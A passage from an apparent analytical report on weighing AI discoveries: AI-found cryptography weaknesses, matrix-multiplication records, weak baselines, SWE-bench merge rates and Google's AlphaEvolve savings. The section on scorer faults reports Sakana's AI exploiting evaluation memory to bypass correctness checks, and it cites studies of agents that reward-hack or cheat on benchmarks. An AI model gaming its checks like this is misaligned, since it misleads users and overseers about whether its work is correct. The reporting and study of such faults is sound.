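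The papers supplied all three. Readers could see that they dealt with lattices, not RSA, and the review group could estimate the resources the attack would need. This corrected the rumour about the unpublished result that Kobeissi had seen. The papers could not rule out other discoveries by AI companies, and two days later the US government announced that the companies had made some.

### Weaknesses without a published cost

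On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a separate NSA press release that described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat".

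The NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin report that its guidance also told them to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for such systems. Some of these methods secure websites, sign software or protect cryptocurrencies. The guidance suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap and left the lattice standards unchanged. It did not say that anyone had broken the methods on its list.

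Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not name the affected algorithms or estimate how much computation an attack would need.

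Press reports and outside experts have pointed to elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method that secures web connections. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken, though Schneier noted that cryptographers use the word "broken" in their own way. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

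Even if these reports are right, they leave out how many operations the attack needs, which matters more than the name of the algorithm. A 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 operations to break. On the million computers used as a yardstick, an attack that needed 2^100 would take 40 million years, one that needed 2^80 would take 38 years and one that needed 2^70 would take two weeks. Cryptographers could call the curve broken in all three cases. The agencies' wording rules out an attack that ordinary criminals could already run on a large scale, but it doesn't clearly rule out one that a government could afford to use against a few valuable targets.

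### When informed people change costly plans

Outsiders who can't check a result can look at whether people who know the details have changed their plans in response, even though the change was expensive or disruptive. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems offline, so a company has good reason not to start one lightly.

Within days, several organisations brought forward their plans to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to migrate their own systems in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027, and Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February 2027.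 NIST said it would soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards.

The most specific change came from Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December. It concerns certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity. From 15 March 2027, 102 days after publication, Chrome intends to reject certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key. About one in four unexpired web certificates currently depends on such a key, according to a count in Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026). Disruption to sites will be limited because nearly all of those certificates will expire before the deadline. Most sites will get a suitable replacement at a routine renewal, and most of the work will fall on the authorities.

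Chrome will still accept authorities that use RSA or P-384, a larger elliptic curve. This choice would be odd if Google were worried only about quantum computers, because a machine that could break P-256 would probably soon threaten the other two as well. It therefore suggests that Google is particularly concerned about P-256. It is also some evidence against the RSA rumour, as is the NSA's acceptance of 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. But Google recommends authorities that follow an existing NSA list of approved methods, so it may have copied the NSA's choice. If so, Chrome's rule and Valsorda's inference both rest on the NSA's judgement and shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

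People may also act as a precaution. Suppose that migrating two years early would cost a bank $10 million, and that a successful attack during those two years would cost it $1 billion. The bank should migrate early if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above 1%. Migrating early therefore shows that the bank considers the threat more than negligible, but not that it expects an attack. The threshold is lower for data that must stay secret for a long time, because adversaries can record the encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

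Most of these organisations had already planned to migrate, so the discoveries can explain only why they sped up. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google had set itself a target of 2029 and that an executive order in June had already given federal agencies deadlines.

The value of a reaction as evidence also depends on who is reacting. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares soared that week. Coins in four bitcoin wallets that had been idle since the currency's first year moved to newer, more secure addresses within hours of the government's warning. Investors were reacting to the same vague announcements as everyone else, so these moves are evidence of fear, not of a practical attack. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing, and he advised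 people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Cloudflare's new deadline is better evidence than his advice, because such advice commits the adviser to little.

HAWK remains the clearest case by this standard. Its designers could examine the whole attack, and they gave up a scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. With the lattice attack, the informed parties mostly kept to their plans. Anthropic is moving to post-quantum standards even though its own research lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of them. It probably would not switch if it expected someone to break them soon, although the older systems it is leaving are a worse choice.

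Soghoian understands that the people who know the details of the December weaknesses have sworn to keep them secret and could lose access if they spoke, so academic cryptographers' silence doesn't show whether they agree or have doubts. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, the AI discoveries may have given the US government no new way to attack, and their counterfactual value would come mainly from prompting defenders to act sooner.

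According to the New York Times report that Tangermann relays, Anthropic knew of the elliptic-curve weakness by October and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI already knew there was something to find, its search was much easier. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how independent the two discoveries were. Separate discoveries would be good evidence that the weaknesses are real and that someone else could find them too.

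The review group has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. These records would show how many systems were attacked in total, which announcements of successful attacks leave out. They would also make failed attacks more informative, since a scheme that withstands months of well-funded work by a model gives users much more reassurance than one that withstands an afternoon's. Such records may become harder to obtain. The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptographic research, including security clearances for staff, according to a Reuters report that Tangermann cites.

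## Benchmark scores and records, and the baselines behind them

Cryptographers can compare a new attack with the key sizes people use. Most AI discoveries have no such published yardstick, so researchers report a score instead, such as more problems solved on a fixed test or a better entry in a table of records.

A benchmark gain shows that a method beat a particular rival on a particular measure under particular conditions. It can mislead if the measure is the wrong quantity, the baseline is weak, the scoring program has a fault, or the test cases differ from those people meet in practice. For example, a weeding robot might set a record for weeds pulled per hour and still disappoint a farmer because it also pulls up lettuces, the previous record-holder was slow, the counter logged each weed twice, or the test field was flatter and drier than the farmer's.

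### From 49 multiplications to 48

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a system called AlphaTensor to search for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. The lab's *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* describes the search as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that shows how far the current algorithm is from a correct one. Each move adds an instruction to the algorithm, and the player wins by turning every number to zero. The textbook method multiplies a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 100 multiplications. People had reduced that to 80, and AlphaTensor reduced it to 76.

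AlphaEvolve, a more general system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for algorithms. The algorithms found this way matched the best known number of multiplications for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The best-known result is for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, where the number fell from 49 to 48. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, called this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

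Theorists care about saving a single multiplication because each entry can be a block of a larger matrix, as in Strassen's method. Multiplying two blocks of m rows by the textbook method takes about 2m³ operations, while adding them takes m². With blocks of 1,000 rows, one block multiplication takes about as many operations as 2,000 block additions.

The saving also repeats. To multiply two n × n matrices, a program cuts each into 16 blocks and applies the method again to each block multiplication until the blocks are single numbers. This takes log₄ n rounds, and each round multiplies the number of multiplications by 48, so the total is

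48^(log₄ n) = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.7925.

Two rounds of Strassen's method need 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications for the same 16 blocks, which gives n^2.8074.

These exponents don't account for additions. According to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a site for users of the mathematics software Maple, AlphaEvolve's algorithm needs 1,264 additions before any optimisation. Two rounds of Strassen's method need 318, or 132 after optimisation. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) optimised the new algorithm and converted it to a form that uses fractions instead of complex numbers. Their most efficient variant takes about 7n^2.7925 operations in total, while Strassen's method with 132 additions takes about 5n^2.8074. The new algorithm therefore needs fewer operations only when the matrices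 have more than (7/5)^(1/0.01487), or about 7 billion, rows. At four bytes per entry, one such matrix would fill about 180 million terabytes.

That calculation puts the new method at an unfair disadvantage, because programmers don't split matrices down to single numbers. They would use one round and pass the blocks to a standard library. One round saves one block multiplication in 49 compared with two rounds of Strassen's method, or about 2%. By the operation counts in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), it also needs about 230 block additions and scalings instead of 132. If every operation took the same time, the new method would be faster for matrices with more than roughly 200 rows. But a processor adding two large blocks spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, so the extra additions take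 far longer than they would under that assumption, and the gain can't exceed 2% in any case. According to the Maple post, memory access is also why Maple generally uses the textbook method.

The count of multiplications also does not account for rounding errors. Contributors to *New 4x4 algorithm found*, another thread on a Julia programming forum, pointed out that AlphaEvolve's search did not measure them. The 2026 paper by Dumas and colleagues tries to reduce them. On one measure, the bound on the error grows as n^2.77 for Strassen's method, n^2.63 for the first version with fractions and n^2.34 for the new one. The new version needs about a fifth more operations than the first, and Strassen's method still has the best bound on some other measures.

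Other researchers soon beat some of these records. According to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026), Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved AlphaTensor's result for 5 × 5 matrices with a human-designed search. Their program starts with a correct algorithm and makes small changes that keep it correct, until a change removes a multiplication. Later versions of this search lowered the 5 × 5 record again and also lowered the 6 × 6 record.

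For 3 × 3 matrices, the best known count remains 23 multiplications, and researchers have turned to reducing the number of additions. The papers cited in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) reduce it from 60 to 52. For 4 × 4 matrices, Epoch AI poses 47 multiplications as an open problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, but warns that someone might solve it with more computing power alone and gain no mathematical insight. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* used AlphaEvolve to reduce the bound on the exponent for matrices of any size. OpenAI improved on that bound in October with a proof of 9/4.

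### Which record did AlphaEvolve break?

The claim about 56 years drew objections, because a method with 48 multiplications is older than Strassen's. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

This replaces two products with three. But a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 8 multiplications for the first matrix, 8 for the second and 32 for the entries of the answer, or 48 in total. Two years later Waksman reduced the total to 46.

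Winograd's identity works only if a₂b₂ equals b₂a₂. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the method fails on blocks and cannot be repeated to multiply larger matrices. DeepMind acknowledges such methods in a footnote to its paper, and that footnote is quoted in the Julia thread.

| Method | Multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices | Works on blocks? | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | Yes | 3 |
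| Winograd (1968) | 48 | No | None |
| Strassen, two rounds (1969) | 49 | Yes | 2.807 |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | No | None |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Yes, in binary arithmetic only | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Yes | 2.792 |

Strassen's method is therefore the right baseline for blocks, but not for two 4 × 4 matrices of plain numbers. AlphaEvolve's algorithm saves nothing on plain numbers, because it also multiplies by fixed constants such as 1/2, which the count of 48 leaves out. A contributor to the Julia thread estimated that a better-optimised version would need 64 multiplications in all, the same as the textbook method. For very large matrices, theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37.

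AlphaEvolve's record is real, but it is narrower than "the fastest way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices". AlphaEvolve may also not have been first. Epoch AI credits it with the first such method for complex numbers, but Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed how common weak baselines are across research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Engineers normally solve these equations with numerical methods that specialists have refined for decades. A trained neural network can give an approximate answer faster, and many articles report speed-ups of a hundred or a thousand times.

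In their review, McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared a network with a standard method on speed or computation required. Of these, 76 claimed that the network did better, 4 that it did worse and 2 that the results were similar or mixed. They then checked the 76 against two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method had to be efficient for the problem.

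The first rule matters because any numerical solver runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. If a comparison ignores accuracy, a solver can appear a hundred times faster than the same solver run at higher accuracy. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were unclear and 14 made a fair comparison. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article had followed a rule, they generally gave it the benefit of the doubt, so the true share of weak baselines may be higher.

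They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the network did worse in seven. In the most cited article, a thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold. In another, the network went from 24 times faster than the standard method to 10 times slower. In a third article, it went from 12 times faster to between 35 and 500 times slower. These ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

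Even a fair speed comparison usually leaves out the computing time needed to train the network. If generating the data and training the network take 1,000 hours of computing, and each simulation then saves one hour, the network saves time overall only after 1,000 simulations.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that unfavourable comparisons go unreported. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 61 mentioned speed or the computation required in the abstract. Only 5 did so among 60 articles on another type of network, which its users generally know to be slower than standard methods. A reader who searches the literature for speed comparisons will therefore find mostly wins, even if losses are common.

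### When the scorer has a fault

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

Outsiders ran the code and could not confirm this. One measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in the code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*. Sakana soon issued a correction. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", the company said in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases, this let it avoid the correctness check.

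This can happen, for example, when the scorer runs a trusted program first and then reuses the same memory for the new kernel. The right answer is still in that memory, so a kernel that computes nothing passes the test very quickly. No one at Sakana had to cheat for this to happen, since a search that keeps the fastest programs will also keep any that a faulty scorer makes look fast. A hundredfold gain over code that professionals had already tuned was a reason to suspect the scorer.

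Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* similarly warns AlphaEvolve's users that the system may find inputs that produce artificially high scores, and advises them to test the winning programs on data kept out of the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses the same precaution to measure the problem across thousands of runs in which AI agents, built on three frontier models, try to speed up GPU kernels and other algorithms. The researchers also score the code on real tasks that the agents cannot see. If an agent's visible score rises but its hidden score does not, the gain is probably false, a problem Sakana's users had to discover for themselves.

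Faulty scorers are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. Frontier models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) given only the task description. Faults can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, and these tests can reject other correct solutions.

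AlphaEvolve's matrix records are much less exposed to this problem. Anyone can confirm that an algorithm multiplies 4 × 4 matrices correctly by verifying 4,096 equations in exact arithmetic.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and the benchmark runs tests to see whether the change solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer also has to read the change and agree to merge it into the main code.

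For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models and decide whether to merge each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI models and which from people.

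The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had originally been accepted. METR counted that 68% as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than they did on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' changes that passed those tests.

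Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which better instructions might fix. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or did not solve the original problem. Maintainers overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models, but the models could not revise their work after comments, as a human contributor normally would, which put them at a disadvantage. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for the models of late 2026. METR also found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when only the best model of each period counted.

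Test cases can also be too narrow in mathematics. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number, but scored it only on perfect squares, which is an easier problem. AlphaEvolve found the best construction for every perfect square, but its answer was only sometimes the best for other numbers.

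### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models succeed on every try, whereas most benchmarks report how often they succeed on one try or on at least one of several. Its 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, are meant to be easy for people. One example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

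Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model gets c of the six right, the chance that four tries chosen from the six are all right is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

If five of six tries are right, the single-try score is 83%. Any four of those tries must include at least one right answer, but the chance that all four are right is only 33%. The score for a family of four questions multiplies this chance across the questions, so it is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right.

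The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the family score. Small differences between models also grew on the family score, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on a single try.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best family score, at 92.4%. Its single-try score was 97.8%, which would have given a family score of only about 70% (0.978^16) if its errors had been spread evenly at random. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Users can learn to avoid such questions, which they can't do with random errors. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little with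 those.

These results don't show that people are more reliable. Human raters without tools tried one question from each of 315 candidate families and got 80.3% right. They got 90.8% right on the 136 families in the final benchmark, but Kelly and colleagues had already removed every family whose question fewer than three of four raters solved. Even the higher figure is below the leading models' single-try scores, and the study did not test whether people can get 16 right in a row. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the models' scores probably understate their reliability on everyday questions.

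Whether to judge an AI system by its best result or its consistency depends on how easily someone can check its output. A mathematician who can verify proofs in Lean needs only one success and can discard the failures. But an AI agent that runs an experiment unsupervised needs to be consistent. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step procedure without a mistake only 22% of the time.

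### The case for fixed scores

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score because it tests thousands of programs, too many for a panel of experts to rate. It can use about 100 hours of computing to test each one. Novikov and colleagues call the automatic score a key advantage, but also a limitation because it rules out problems that need manual experiments.

Fixed scores also allow exact comparison. One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one so that they all touch it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, a new record. The number of spheres is clearly the right measure, because the problem is to maximize it. The announcement also gives success rates across more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%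 of the time.

Some record-setting constructions have since proved useful to theorists. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve used a score to find a small network that helps prove how hard MAX-4-CUT is. MAX-4-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups.

To improve benchmarks, McGreivy and Hakim recommend challenges like CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein shapes. The problem should matter to scientists in the field, be impossible or very hard to solve with standard methods, and have answers that can be checked reliably. Entrants in such a challenge cannot choose a weak baseline. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence.

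Researchers can also change what they score. In a separate experiment, DeepMind had AlphaTensor minimise running time on two particular chips instead of the number of multiplications. On those chips, it found algorithms that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the commonly used ones. That is a much more useful result than 48 multiplications against 49, although a company with different chips would have to repeat the search. DeepMind later used AlphaEvolve in a similar way on code that Google runs in its own data centres.

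## Savings measured in working systems

A program that a company adopts has to work with the company's other software and handle inputs nobody chose in advance, so adoption is stronger evidence of usefulness than a high score. But adoption doesn't show whether the company could have saved as much another way, how much engineering time the program took, or which other discoveries the company tried and dropped. Google's use of AlphaEvolve is a good case for these questions because Google has published figures for both individual programs and whole systems.

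### Fitting jobs onto machines

Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg already used to choose between machines and wrote a better one. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The new rule gives the machine a score of

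−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and favours the machine with the highest score. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c equals m, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. Borg would favour the first machine. Putting the job on the second would leave 72 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 processors to use it.

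Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator, using recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and Google then introduced it across all its data centres. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Although outsiders can't repeat the measurement, this is the strongest of AlphaEvolve's results, because the figure comes from the working system and the baseline was the rule Google already used.

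### How a 23% gain becomes 1%

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users, gave half of them to AlphaEvolve and kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

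The two figures show how much of the training time the kernel took. Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the 23% refers to "practical running time". If the kernel's running time fell by 23% and it took a fraction f of the total, then

0.23 × f = 0.01, so f ≈ 4.3%.

If 23% faster instead meant 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by about 19% and its share was about 5.3%.

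The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If one part of a program takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Cutting the kernel's running time by 23% makes it about 1.3 times faster, which makes the whole of training about 1.01 times faster. If the kernel had taken half the training time, the same improvement would have saved 11.5%. As it was, even a kernel that took no time at all could have saved only 4.3%.

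AlphaEvolve also sped up code for FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. According to Google's announcement, the FlashAttention kernel from one version of a model that Google runs at large scale became up to 32.5% faster. Human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for all possible inputs. But Novikov and colleagues do not say whether Google deployed it, or what share of the model's running time the kernel takes. Until Google reports a figure for the whole model, the 32.5% is a benchmark gain. If the kernel took a fifth of the model's running time, for example, a 32% cut in the kernel's time would reduce the model's by 6.4%.

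### Small percentages of very large bills

The money a discovery saves is the percentage saved multiplied by the size of the bill. A company that spends $10,000 a month on computing would save $70 a month from a 0.7% cut. Google spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, and roughly 60% of that went on servers, according to Live in the Future, a small website. On those figures, 0.7% of one year's server purchases is about $380 million. This rough estimate assumes that Google would otherwise have bought machines to replace the stranded capacity.

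Claude's 3SUM algorithm overturned a belief that theorists had relied on for decades, but nobody will save money by running it. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is far better known than AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, but it saves at most 2% in the few programs that might use it. The scheduling rule fits in a few lines of code and settles no open question, but it saves far more money because Google applies it to almost everything it computes.

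### What Google might have done otherwise

The 0.7% compares AlphaEvolve's rule with the old one, but Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Google chose AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and because engineers could read, predict and debug it. If the neural network would have recovered 0.5%, for example, AlphaEvolve added only 0.2 percentage points, plus the benefit of simpler code. Novikov and colleagues do not give the network's figure.

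AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, known as Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google's designers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming chip, so it succeeded by the test of adoption. But the ordinary software that Google uses later in the design process found the same improvement independently. The chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve, although finding the improvement earlier may have saved some work.

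The main benefit of using AlphaEvolve on the kernel may have been the engineering time it saved. The paper says that it cut tuning time from several months to days, while the announcement by Novikov and colleagues says from weeks to days. Either saving would let Google tune kernels that it would otherwise have left alone. But specifying the problem beforehand can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

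Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering projects, all successful, so readers can't calculate how often such projects fail. Their May 2026 follow-up adds more successes. AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where a similar effort had taken people months. It also improved Spanner, a Google database, which now writes 20% less data to storage for each request. The follow-up describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. Regular use is good evidence that it saves Google effort overall, because engineers would probably stop using a tool that usually wasted their time.

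### What outside users compared it with

Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve, and customers have reported gains from using it. The table draws on the May 2026 follow-up and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

| User | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic (warehouses) | 10.4% better routing | Its own earlier routing program |
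| Schrödinger (chemistry software) | About 4 times faster | Its own code, which used simple loops |
| Klarna (payments) | Twice the training speed | Its existing training program for one large model |
| WPP (advertising) | 5–10% better predictions | Its earlier models, including hand-tuned ones |
| Coolblue (online shop) | Over 5% less forecasting error | The forecast it was already using |
| Kinaxis (supply-chain software) | Over 90% less running time | Its mature algorithms, on benchmark data |

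FM Logistic's case has the clearest link to daily work. In a Polish warehouse with more than 17,700 picking locations, workers on electric trucks collect goods for several orders at once. The company's earlier program built each route by choosing whatever looked best at each step. AlphaEvolve started from that program and scored new versions on 60 tours, according to *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026). The score rewarded short distances and penalised overloaded trucks, missed orders and slow calculation. Working out this score was a key part of the project, according to Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve 'global first'*.

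The winning program now runs in the warehouse. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria put the saving at more than 15,000 kilometres a year "at full operational scale". If the trucks average 10 kilometres an hour, that is 1,500 hours of driving a year, slightly less than one full-time job. They credit four people at FM Logistic and at least ten at Google, so the project may not have paid for itself at one warehouse. The program would be worth more if FM Logistic used it at other sites, which the company is considering. FM Logistic's percentage saving is about fifteen times Google's 0.7%, but the total saved is far smaller.

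Schrödinger's fourfold gain came from a weaker starting point. The slowest step in the company's molecular simulation software was the Ewald sum, which adds up forces between distant atoms. Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026), in *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve*, say that the old code often used simple loops for this step. AlphaEvolve replaced them with matrix multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, and the speed score rose from 7.9 to nearly 30. Programmers commonly speed up slow loops this way, though no established method existed for this step. Schrödinger has yet to test AlphaEvolve against kernels that specialists wrote by hand for graphics chips.

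The measurement does not fully support the title's claim about molecular discovery. Sanu and Nawalgaria report that training and running Schrödinger's neural networks became four times faster, but discovering a drug also involves making and testing compounds. Even in computing, a fourfold speed-up cuts four months of work to one, whereas a Schrödinger employee speaks of "days rather than months".

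These accounts all come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, and from satisfied customers. They give few details about failures, although Sanu and Nawalgaria mention that at first only 40 of 5,000 candidate programs were both correct and faster. Customers who tried AlphaEvolve and gave up would not appear on Google's list. The examples are good evidence that AlphaEvolve can help outside Google, but they don't show how often it does.

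### AlphaDev and the sorting of short lists

Google DeepMind had put an AI discovery into widely used software before AlphaEvolve. In 2023 it announced AlphaDev, which had found faster routines for sorting very short lists. The maintainers of LLVM's C++ standard library adopted its routines for three, four and five items, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted by a forum user, ericjmorey. AlphaDev also found routines for lists of varying length, but the passage does not list them among those adopted.

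Sorting was up to 70% faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, because the library sorts a long list by dividing it repeatedly and uses the short routines only on the small pieces at the end. By Amdahl's law, if the short routines took 70% less time and the whole sort took 1.7% less, the short routines accounted for about 2.4% of the original running time.

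The programmer justine (2023) showed that AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items uses 17 instructions instead of 18 because it leaves out an unnecessary one that copies a value. Even a saving this small can add up in a standard library, because so many programs sort lists.

Other people have since found better routines. The company blog post *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* describes one for three items that needs only nine instructions, because it uses instructions that process several values at once. It takes 13–41% less time than AlphaDev's on most of the chips tested, but 9% more on one. A person achieved a larger gain for long lists by changing a different part of the library. In March 2022, *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) proposed a better way to divide lists of numbers and reported up to 50% better performance. Specialists had already made the part that AlphaDev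 improved nearly as fast as they could.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

AlphaChip is harder to judge, because Google has used it in several generations of chips while outside researchers have found that older methods usually do better. It uses reinforcement learning to place macros, the large blocks of a chip such as memory. It places one block at a time and receives a reward based on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout is.

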